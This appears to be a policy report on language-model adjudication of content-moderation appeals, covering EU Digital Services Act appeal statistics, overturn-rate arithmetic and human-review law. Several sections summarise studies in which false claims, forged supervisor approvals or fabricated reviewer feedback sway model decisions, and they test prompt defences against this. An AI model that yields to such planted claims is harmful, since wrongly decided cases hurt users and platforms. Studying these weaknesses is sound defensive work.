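Language models could reduce part of the risk. A model can examine an image within seconds, so a platform that uses one has less reason to remove everything to meet the 48-hour deadline. If someone files a false request against footage of a protest, the model should easily recognise that the footage isn't intimate. But if the request targets an adult performer who agreed to publication, the model can't confirm that consent from the image. The platform would need evidence from the performer, and it may not get it in time.

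## Can a report or an appeal talk the model out of a correct decision?

The claims in a single report can also mislead an adjudicator. Someone reporting a photograph might write that the woman in it never agreed to its publication. On appeal, the man who posted it might reply that she signed a release form and that he has attached a copy. The platform has checked neither claim, and either could change the right decision if it were true.

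A language model reads the policy, the platform's records and the parties' claims as one continuous text. Headings can label each part, but they are only more text. Training makes a model more likely to follow these labels but doesn't guarantee it. To decide correctly, the model has to keep track of where each statement came from while it applies the rules.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of them, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. In most of them, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert. A model may therefore give a reporter's allegation more weight if the platform's software copies it into the case summary as an established fact than if the reporter makes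 it directly.

### The same claim, sent separately

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested what happens when the labels are right. They had a language model draft 130 requests that should clearly be denied under written rules because the records lack one required item, such as a receipt. The model reviewing each request saw the rules, a fact sheet marked as verified, and a customer's note marked as "their own words, not a verified fact". Two people checked a sample of 53 cases, including some that should clearly be approved, and agreed with the intended decision every time.

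One request was an insurance claim for a food mixer and twelve plates broken by a falling cabinet. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied it for lack of proof of ownership. The customer replied, falsely, that a copy of the receipt was attached, and the model approved the claim. When the researchers put the same message in a new copy of the claim, the model denied it because nobody had verified the receipt.

A reply to a denial differs from a new request in several ways, so the researchers also compared two more similar versions. They put the false claim either in a second note inside the original request or in a separate message after the scripted reply "Noted." Every approval in the table is a mistake.

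| Model | Reasoning | Approved, claim inside request | Approved, claim sent separately | Gap in points | Gap when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.2 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | on | 0.4% | 5.7% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | off | 46.4% | 62.1% | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 18.5% | 28.4% | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 7.8% | 13.8% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
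| Seed-2.0-Mini | off | 43.6% | 43.1% | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | on | 51.4% | 94.4% | 43.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | on | 0% | 0% | 0 | not repeated |

The gap was statistically significant in six of the first seven rows, and the repeat confirmed it in four. Haiku's gaps were in the same direction in the repeat but small enough to be chance. Seed without reasoning showed no gap, but only because it wrongly approved more than 40% of requests in both conditions.

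The separate message was also labeled "reply" instead of "additional note". When the labels were identical, a gap of 21 to 41 points remained for DeepSeek and Luna without reasoning and for Seed with reasoning. A later message may look newer than the records, making "none on file" seem out of date.

GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the 130 requests in any condition, so this weakness is not inevitable. But the researchers tested it only once per case, and its own judgments had helped select the cases. Its true error rate on false claims sent after a denial could still be as high as 2.7%.

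Made-up facts swayed the models much more than arguments or tone did. Customer notes that argued from the existing facts, appealed for sympathy, or insulted and threatened the reviewer raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. Notes with a made-up fact raised them by 6 to 22 points in models without reasoning. A forged supervisor's approval also generally failed, except with Seed, which approved 42.1% of such requests with reasoning on and 3.6% with it off.

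*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) also found that emotional stories had almost no effect on loan, grade-appeal and medical-triage decisions. Across eight models, the stories changed approval rates by an average of −0.1 points, while a change in the relevant facts led to the right new decision 82% of the time. The stories deliberately contained no relevant facts, but real abuse reports rarely separate emotion from evidence. A frightened person's account of being followed home is both an emotional appeal and evidence of a threat.

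Yao and colleagues studied only refund, insurance, university and banking requests, so applying their results to abuse reports is an inference. It is most plausible for reports that depend on a fact outside the post, such as consent or identity, because a false claim can take the place of missing evidence, as the imaginary receipt did. It is less plausible for an obvious slur, where the evidence is in the post. The models in their study also had to approve or deny at once, while a platform could ask to see the document. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that fabricated reviewer feedback lowers accuracy in hate-speech moderation. For most tested models, more of the loss came from condemning harmless posts than from excusing hateful ones.

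### When reconsidering helps

A second look is worthwhile only if it fixes more mistakes than it creates. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out when that happens for yes-or-no decisions. Let *a* be the share of first decisions that are right, *h* the share of right decisions that the model then reverses, and *b* the share of wrong decisions that it reverses. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer always corrects it, so reconsidering gains (1 − *a*)*b* and loses *ah*. The gain is larger only if

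*b* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If half of the first decisions are right, reconsidering them improves accuracy as long as the model changes wrong decisions more often than right ones. If 90% are right, it has to change wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate it changes right ones.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from a supplied excerpt and was right 91.8% of the time. It then answered again after reading an argument, attributed to a specialist, for the opposite answer. In 1,000 such decisions, it would reverse 254 of its 918 right answers (27.7%) and correct 57 of its 82 wrong ones (70.0%), lowering accuracy by 19.7 points to about 72%. It was two and a half times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but because it began with about 11 right answers for every wrong one, it would have had to be more than 11 times as likely for accuracy to rise.

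Disagreement without any argument also made the models less accurate. In the main experiment, five models answered up to 1,989 questions on medicine, science and law, then were told that a specialist assistant had given the opposite answer. Accuracy fell for all five, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The researchers also tested four newer models on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts. The table shows two models from each group, with the break-even ratio calculated from the accuracy of their first answers.

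| Model | Right at first | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers fixed | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 points |

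Claude Opus 4.8 was the only one of the nine models to pass the break-even point. It changed seven of its 249 answers, four for the better and three for the worse. It fixed few of its mistakes, so its advantage came from rarely giving up a correct answer.

Calling the other assistant a specialist increased reversals in four of the five main models. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. A "trusted flagger" label on a notice is similar, so a platform should test its model's decisions with and without it.

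For appeals, *a* is the accuracy of the decisions that people challenge, which may be much lower than the accuracy of all decisions. If only 60% of the challenged decisions were right, the model would have to change wrong ones more than 1.5 times as often as right ones for appeals to improve accuracy. Tang and Lin also kept the evidence fixed, so their results are a warning about disagreement that adds no evidence. A real appeal can supply something the first decision lacked, such as the friendly conversation around an apparent insult.

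### Defences against persuasion

The customer's messages in Yao and colleagues' tests already had the label "not a verified fact", and many models approved the requests anyway. The researchers then added an instruction that told the models to treat everything the customer writes, before or after a decision, as unverified and to decide only from the fact sheet. In a separate test, they ended the last message with a line saying that the records had been rechecked and were unchanged. The table shows how often each model approved a request when the false claim followed a denial.

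| Model | Reasoning | No added defence | "Everything is unverified" | "Records unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 85.4% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | on | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | off | 36.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 44.0% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 22.4% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | off | 80.3% | 58.7% | 61.0% |
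| Seed-2.0-Mini | on | 95.3% | 40.7% | 74.8% |

The instruction worked well for three of the four model families, but a polite promise from the platform to consider any additional information could undo much of its effect. When the scripted reply included that promise, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of the requests despite the instruction. Many customer-service replies include a similar promise, so platforms should check their automatic messages as well as their prompts.

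Stating that the records were unchanged removed any significant gap between separate and merged claims, except for Seed with reasoning on. It did not always prevent the mistake, as DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 42% of the requests after a plain "Noted." A platform can honestly say the records are unchanged only if it has rechecked them.

Neither defence made the models noticeably harsher on requests that clearly deserved approval, though there were only 15 of these. Haiku did become stricter on requests where the fact sheet itself confirmed the missing item. When Haiku answered without reasoning, the instruction lowered its approval rate for these requests from 86.2% to 76.7%.

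Tang and Lin told the model to change its answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, this cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 when the other assistant gave a bare answer. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave reasons. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to a wrong answer 20.2% of the time, down from 24.7%, and none of the other six models improved significantly.

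#### Judging the case afresh

Another option is to judge the appeal in a new conversation instead of continuing the old one. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then read another model's reasoning for a different answer. GPT-4.1 adopted the other answer 36% of the time when a user gave it as a reply, but 27% of the time when the model compared both answers side by side. Six of the other seven models also adopted the other answer less often in the side-by-side comparison, while GPT-4o-mini adopted it more often.

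The side-by-side comparison was also the most selective. On average, the share of wrong answers it fixed was 24.6 percentage points higher than the share of right answers it turned wrong. The difference was 21.1 points for a reply with full reasoning and 17.1 points for a reply that only asserted another answer.

Even that advantage may be too small to improve a good first-line adjudicator. The eight models' average results imply that about 56% of wrong answers were corrected and 31% of right ones became wrong, a ratio of 1.8. By Tang and Lin's formula, the comparison would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 64% of the first decisions were right. These were older models, and the questions weren't about moderation, so the exact figure won't carry over.

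Whether to hide the first decision from the model also depends on the model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 court cases on which the judges had disagreed. Each model decided a case from the facts, then read an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, switched sides in 11% of trials when it could not see its earlier decision and in 55% when it could. GPT-5.1 switched less often when it could see its earlier decision, in 11% of trials compared with 17% when it could not.

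Hearing both parties together largely removed this tendency to give in to whoever had spoken last. But stronger advocates still typically won 58% to 71% of the time across 20 model set-ups. Swapping the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Neither side in these cases was plainly wrong, so the closest equivalent in moderation is a borderline post. A platform could run such a case in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign of doubt, whoever makes the final decision.

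#### Checking before the model decides

Yao and colleagues recommend verifying new evidence and adding it to the fact sheet before the model decides. Telling the model about the check in a message is less reliable. After a message confirmed the missing fact, Haiku with reasoning approved 97.0% of requests without the "everything is unverified" instruction and 75.0% with it.

If the man who posted the photograph sends a release form, the platform should therefore check the form, update the record and ask the model for a new decision. The platform can check a receipt against a shop's sales records, but checking a release form may require contacting the woman in the photograph, which takes time and could expose her to further pressure if she reported the photograph.

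## What do appeal outcomes reveal about first decisions?

An appeal is one of the few times a platform decides the same case twice, and the EU requires large platforms to publish how often the two decisions differ. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

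The 30% covers only contested decisions, and people are far more likely to contest some decisions than others, so we can't conclude from it that platforms get three in ten of all decisions wrong.

### Reversals on eight platforms

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their transparency reports, and the first round covers July to December 2025. The complaint figures below come from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a comparison of eight social networks by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The last column gives each platform's own estimate of the precision of its automated moderation, taken from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

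| Platform | Complaints a month per million users | Complaints reversed | Median time to decide | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 446 | 69% | 7 hours | 98% |
| TikTok | 14,093 | 46% | 1.9 hours | 98% |
| Instagram | 4,895 | 40% | 12 minutes | 97% |
| Facebook | 4,122 | 30% | 1.1 hours | 96% |
| Pinterest | 653 | 28% | 7.3 hours | 96% |
| YouTube | 139 | 27% | 4 hours | 86% |
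| Snapchat | 219 | 12% | 11 hours | 94% |
| X | 1,624 | 6% | 104 hours | 99.8% |

Platforms that reverse more decisions on appeal do not necessarily make more mistakes. LinkedIn reversed its decision in more than two-thirds of complaints but reported 98% precision, while YouTube reported the lowest precision and reversed only 27%.

Some of the differences come from how complaints are counted. X's reversal rate is only 6% because three in four complaints to X never reached a decision. X reversed about a quarter of those that did. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 9.6% for YouTube over the same six months. Maynard counted 7 million complaints, while the Danish figures imply about 400,000, probably because Maynard's total includes advertising.

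The precision column is the closest these reports come to a separate result for automated decisions, but it also requires caution. YouTube reported that its automated systems found 0.15% of violations in users' content and 99.96% in advertisements, a gap that Trujillo and colleagues could not explain. EU rules also let platforms choose how to calculate accuracy, although they must describe the method. A platform could count every decision that isn't overturned as accurate, so rejecting more appeals would raise its score.

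### From overturn rate to error rate

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Of the 20,000 people it treated wrongly, 40% appeal, which makes 8,000 appeals. Of the 980,000 it treated correctly, 2% appeal, which makes 19,600. A perfect reviewer grants the 8,000 and rejects the rest, so the overturn rate is 8,000 out of 27,600, or 29%, even though only 2% of the original decisions were wrong.

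The next table changes only how many correctly treated people appeal. In every row, the platform makes 20,000 mistakes and corrects 8,000 of them.

| Correctly treated people who appeal | Total appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12,900 | 62% |
| 1% | 17,800 | 45% |
| 2% | 27,600 | 29% |
| 5% | 57,000 | 14% |
| 10% | 106,000 | 8% |

A platform could therefore cut its overturn rate from 62% to 8% by adding an appeal button that leads more people to appeal, without improving any of its first decisions.

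If every appeal were decided correctly, the odds that an appeal succeeds would equal the odds that a decision is wrong, multiplied by how much likelier wrongly treated people are to appeal than others. In the example, they are 20 times as likely (40% against 2%). The same formula can be used to estimate the error rate from the overturn rate. If wrongly treated people in the EU were 20 times as likely to appeal, a 30% overturn rate would imply that about 2% of decisions were wrong. If they were five times as likely, it would imply about 8%, and if everyone were equally likely to appeal, 30%. To find the actual error rate, a platform would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested.

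Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer in the example rejected 10% of valid appeals and granted 10% of invalid ones, the overturn rate would rise to 33%, even though 800 people with a good case would lose their appeals.

### A minimum number of mistakes

Appeals are more useful for showing the minimum number of mistakes a platform has made. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper, Meta employees Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison divide reversals by all decisions instead of by appeals. In their example, 8,000 reversals in a million decisions show that at least 0.8% were wrong. Mistakes that nobody appeals can only push the true error rate above this minimum, so it holds regardless of who appeals.

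The method works only if each reversal applies to one of the decisions being counted and the reviewer used the same evidence and standard as the first adjudicator. It can show that a platform missed an accuracy target, but it cannot show that the platform met one.

A rough version of this check raises the question of whether Instagram's precision is as high as 97%. In the second half of 2025, Instagram received about 8.5 million complaints in the EU and reversed its decision in 40% of them, or 3.4 million. Trujillo and colleagues list about 56 million actions that Instagram took on its own initiative under its rules, so the reversals were equal to about 6% of those actions. At 97% precision, only 3% of the actions, or about 1.7 million, would be wrong.

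The two sets of figures may not describe the same decisions. Most of Instagram's actions restricted accounts, whereas the template is for reporting the precision of automated content removal. Some complaints may also have come from people whose reports Instagram rejected, or concerned decisions made before July. But the figures would still conflict unless these and similar differences explained about half of the reversals.

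Meta's worldwide estimate fits the complaints better. It estimated that about one in ten removals in the third quarter of 2025 was wrong. If that rate applied to all 56 million actions, about 5.6 million would be mistakes, which is more than the 3.4 million reversals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

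### Who doesn't appeal

TikTok received about 100 times as many complaints per user as YouTube. It also took about 29 times as many actions per user on its own initiative, which explains much of the gap. TikTok still received roughly five complaints for every 100 such actions, compared with between one and two for YouTube.

A low complaint rate can mean that users accept the decisions, but the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that it can also mean they don't know the platform acted against them, or that a confusing process puts them off. The Commission has provisionally found that Meta's process makes it hard for users to explain their objections or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Some users may also fear a penalty. By Maynard's count, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded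 complaints" in six months.

Unequal access to appeals can hide the bias that an earlier section described. Suppose a platform wrongly penalises one group 1,000 times and another group 2,000 times. If 40% of the wrongful penalties in the first group are appealed but only 20% in the second, a perfect review process would reverse 400 penalties in each group. A regulator looking only at reversals would conclude that the platform treats the groups alike.

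Reporters are even less well represented in these statistics. Under the DSA, people whose reports the platform rejects can also complain, but they often have less at stake than someone who has lost an account. A bystander who reported a racist comment may not bother to complain. False negatives are therefore likely to produce fewer appeals than false positives.

Few companies publish separate figures for appeals by people who filed reports. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers Tumblr, which received 161 appeals against its decisions on reports in the first half of 2025. Tumblr approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid. It therefore decided only two appeals on their merits, too few to indicate how often it wrongly rejected a report.

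### Reversals without a mistake

An adjudicator can make the best decision the evidence allows and still have it reversed on appeal. For example, a seller can win an appeal by supplying a safety certificate that was missing when the product was removed. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an online marketplace, where reviewers granted 19. The successful appeals typically took more investigation than the others, so the second reviewer often had evidence that the first had lacked. New evidence may also explain why the shopping site SHEIN reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided, and Google Shopping in 90.3%.

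Other reversals reflect a difference of opinion. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that 13.5% of 4.3 million moderation actions on Reddit belonged to cases on which moderators had disagreed. Often a person had restored a comment that a bot removed, or a senior moderator had overruled a junior one. The study describes the first pattern as overmoderation by bots, which is fair when the comment was plainly harmless. But when the comment was borderline, the reversal may show only that the last person to decide had a different view.

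Platforms also restore content because they have changed a rule, or as a gesture of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore subtract an estimated share of reversals that don't correct a real mistake. In their example, a platform that aims for at most 3% wrongful removals reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals didn't correct a real mistake.

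A rejected appeal does not prove that the first decision was correct. If the first adjudicator and the reviewer misread the policy in the same way, the reviewer will uphold the mistake, which lowers the overturn rate.

### What outside reviewers found

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the DSA. These bodies charge users little or nothing, and platforms must engage with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. According to the Commission, in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

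One of the largest published sets of results is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

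The centre makes a default decision when a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. Users won 88% of the time when defaults are counted, and 59% of the time when the centre saw the content. Only the 59% figure is evidence of the quality of the original decisions.

Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report a similar gap at User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed in substance. Maynard found that 85.5% of outside decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, a figure that defaults probably also inflate.

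#### Results by policy and platform

Appeals Centre Europe's results differ depending on whether the platform had removed the content or left it up. The table covers only decisions made after review.

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
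| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |

The disputed decisions on restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, were mostly too strict. The centre more often found decisions on hate speech too lenient, and it found many mistakes in both directions on fraud. Some of these samples are tiny, so small differences between policies mean little.

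Overturn rates for removals were similar across platforms, at 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. Rates varied more widely for hate speech that platforms had left up after a report, at 58% for YouTube, 61% for Facebook, 74% for Instagram and 83% for TikTok.

These 1,006 hate-speech cases are the best public evidence that platforms wrongly reject some harm reports, but they can't show how often. Three civil-society groups that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes the centre reviewed about content left up. Such groups know the rules and can pick strong cases. The centre sided with one of them, the Slovak association digiQ, 84% of the time, but added that platforms may never have assessed some of the posts digiQ reported, so some of these cases may not involve a first decision at all.

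The centre also judges whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, interpreted in light of human rights. A platform may dispute that interpretation. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms differ sharply in whether they act on outside decisions. User Rights reports that the final outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases and around 13% of Meta cases.

#### Suspensions without evidence

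Account suspensions were the most common subject of disputes, but these disputes produced the least information. By March 2026, users had sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 disputes about suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible. The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension, but it received enough content to review fewer than 150 cases. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. In some cases, platforms said they couldn't find it.

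The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review, its lowest rate for any type of dispute. Suspensions may be more accurate than removals, or platforms may have found it easier to produce the evidence when they had a good case. The thousands of default decisions show that a platform can ban someone and later be unable or unwilling to show an outsider why, but they don't show that the suspensions were wrong.

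### Banned accounts at an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures on the accounts it bans. They appear in *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the appeal numbers for late 2025. The table's last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
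|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic received between three and four appeals per 100 bans in all three periods, so a change in how readily people appeal doesn't obviously explain the higher success rate. The bans may have become less accurate, or the reviewers may have become more generous. Anthropic may also have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. For example, it bans accounts created in countries it doesn't serve, and someone wrongly placed in one of them may be able to prove where they live.

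The overturned bans again give only a minimum for the number of mistaken bans. If many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to spammers who never intended to appeal, the error rate among ordinary customers could be much higher than 3.7 per 1,000. The periods also don't match exactly, because Anthropic may decide an appeal months after the ban.

Anthropic comes closer than the social networks to publishing results for language models. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company uses prompted or specially trained Claude models to detect violations of its usage policy. But the company also matches images against databases of known child abuse material, and the report's totals don't show which method led to a ban or whether a person approved it. The Claude models monitor conversations with a chatbot, so most of the bans probably didn't begin with a harm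 report.

None of these figures covers only decisions made by language models, and no platform appears to publish one that does. TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Global Dating Insights, but automated decisions can come from a language model, an older classifier or a simple match with a known image. Meta credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook in early 2026 but doesn't say how many of their removals it later reversed. To separate the results, a platform would have to record what kind of adjudicator made each first decision and publish the number of decisions, appeals and reversals for each kind.

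## Should a language model decide the appeal as well?

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the reviewer notices something the first adjudicator missed. A language model can read each appeal within seconds, but a model that made the original mistake may well repeat it.

### Arguments for automated appeals

The main argument for letting a model decide appeals is volume. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in one three-month period, and users can contest any removal. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that human review of every contested decision is neither practical nor desirable. Moderators already work to quotas that leave little time for thought, and people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion (automation bias). The scholars think that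 giving each moderator more cases would mostly lead to more rubber-stamping.

The practicality of human review depends on how long each appeal takes. EU users contested 165 million decisions in two years. If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, spending 30 seconds on each of those decisions would take about 430 reviewers across all platforms, and spending ten minutes would take about 8,600. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's worldwide moderation staff at 15,000. Careful human review of every EU complaint would therefore be expensive but possible, at least until a better process attracted more complaints.

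A model can also read a user's whole explanation and write a reason for every decision, which a person with 30 seconds can't do. Automation spares people some unpleasant work too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, acknowledges that moderators often review horrific material for little pay and with great harm to their mental health. It adds that the people who train the models face similar conditions.

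Another advantage of using the same system for both stages is consistency. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, explains that platforms commonly use the same tools for appeals as for first decisions. If the two stages apply different standards, a platform can repeatedly revoke and restore the same penalty. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case from 2026, in which Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright and then reinstated it.

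### Arguments against

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) make eight recommendations on behalf of EFF. On appeals, they recommend that users be able to supply context and that human moderators promptly decide the case. They also recommend that companies use automation to help moderators instead of replacing them, and disclose when and how they use it. Companies should also audit their systems for bias, especially in less-used languages and conflict zones, hold outside vendors to the same standards, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. The last two recommendations are that lawmakers should not mandate automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression.

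The strongest reason to use a different reviewer for appeals is that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The Oversight Board wrote in June 2026 that appeals against account bans don't work if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". Suppose a model wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. If a second run repeats 95% of the mistakes, it restores 50 accounts. A different model that repeats half of them restores 500, and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's, restores 900.

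A model that only rereads the file also can't find new facts. Constantin reports that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, and that she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted the material, a model would correctly find a violation every time it reviewed the file. Login records or an identity check might have shown that Rodney wasn't responsible. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

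Critics also want a person to be accountable for the decision. Griffin and Stallman give this little weight because the DSA already makes the platform accountable to regulators. They also doubt that a quick review by a poorly paid worker on another continent does much for a user's dignity. Their objection to token review is fair, but Rodney still had no one who could reopen her case, even though a regulator could fine Meta.

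### Legitimacy in hard cases

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that accuracy is the wrong goal for hard cases, because people reasonably disagree about the right answer. By Huang's count, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in 20 years, and justices dissented in 26 of them. A case can be hard because its facts are complex, a rule is vague, several rules conflict, or a rule's wording works against its purpose. For example, Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The photograph broke the company's ban on child nudity but was historically important, and Facebook later restored it.

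Huang wants decisions in easy cases to be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, Huang cares most about legitimacy, meaning that people have good reason to accept the platform's power over their speech even when they lose. A platform earns legitimacy by justifying its decisions well and letting users take part in the process. Trained experts give the best justifications, so Huang would leave hard cases to them. There are too few experts to hear everyone, so language models would pick out the hard cases, gather background information, draft explanations and discuss the decisions with users.

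Huang worries that models are slower and more expensive than older classifiers, but this matters less for appeals because there are far fewer appeals than posts. The role Huang gives to explanations is more questionable. Huang cites research in which models wrote good explanations after people told them the outcome. This saves experts time, but a model that can justify any decision it is given can also justify a wrong one, and a user may then accept a decision the platform should have reversed.

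Many appeals also have a right answer that someone could find. It may be complicated to establish whether a hacker controlled an account, which would make the appeal a hard case by Huang's definition. But the owner needs the platform to get the answer right, and good reasoning would do little to make up for a mistaken refusal.

### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain, for free, when a platform removes their content, suspends their account or rejects their report. The text, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". If a complaint shows that a decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified people to supervise these decisions, and it doesn't allow platforms to leave them entirely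 to software.

An appeal system with no human involvement therefore breaks the law. The text is less clear about whether a person must look at every complaint. Griffin and Stallman think this isn't required, because supervision can mean overseeing the process as a whole, and Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory introduction, applies human review to complaint-handling "systems", not to individual complaints. But Article 20(6) is about how platforms take decisions. If staff check one complaint in 100 and software alone settles the other 99, those 99 decisions still seem solely automated.

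The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a comparable rule in Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Losing an account that supports a business is much more likely to count as a significant effect than losing one comment.

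Neither law specifies how long a human reviewer must spend on a case. Griffin and Stallman propose that policy experts study representative samples of decisions and use what they find to correct the system. They make an exception for people who lose access to a platform altogether. These users, apart from spammers and owners of duplicate accounts, should generally be able to appeal to a person and communicate with them.

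Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal a pattern, such as repeated misreading of one dialect, that reviewers working on separate cases might miss. It doesn't help someone whose wrongful ban falls outside the sample unless the platform also reopens similar cases. Supervision of an individual decision means little unless the reviewer has access to the evidence, time to examine it and the authority to reverse the decision. A platform could test this supervision by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

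### Who decided the appeals in 2026?

Meta said in March 2026 that people would continue to make the final decision on appeals against account bans. That statement describes existing practice as well as a plan, but several users' experiences seem to contradict it.

In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that she could reach only AI chatbots at Meta. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not allow another appeal, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which cites CBC News. Meta never told her which rule she had broken. It answered press questions only by pointing to a blog post.

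TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* attributes the closure to Meta's AI, but these facts don't establish that. Meta's support assistant answers questions about removals and appeals, so a user could talk only to a chatbot even if a person decided the appeal.

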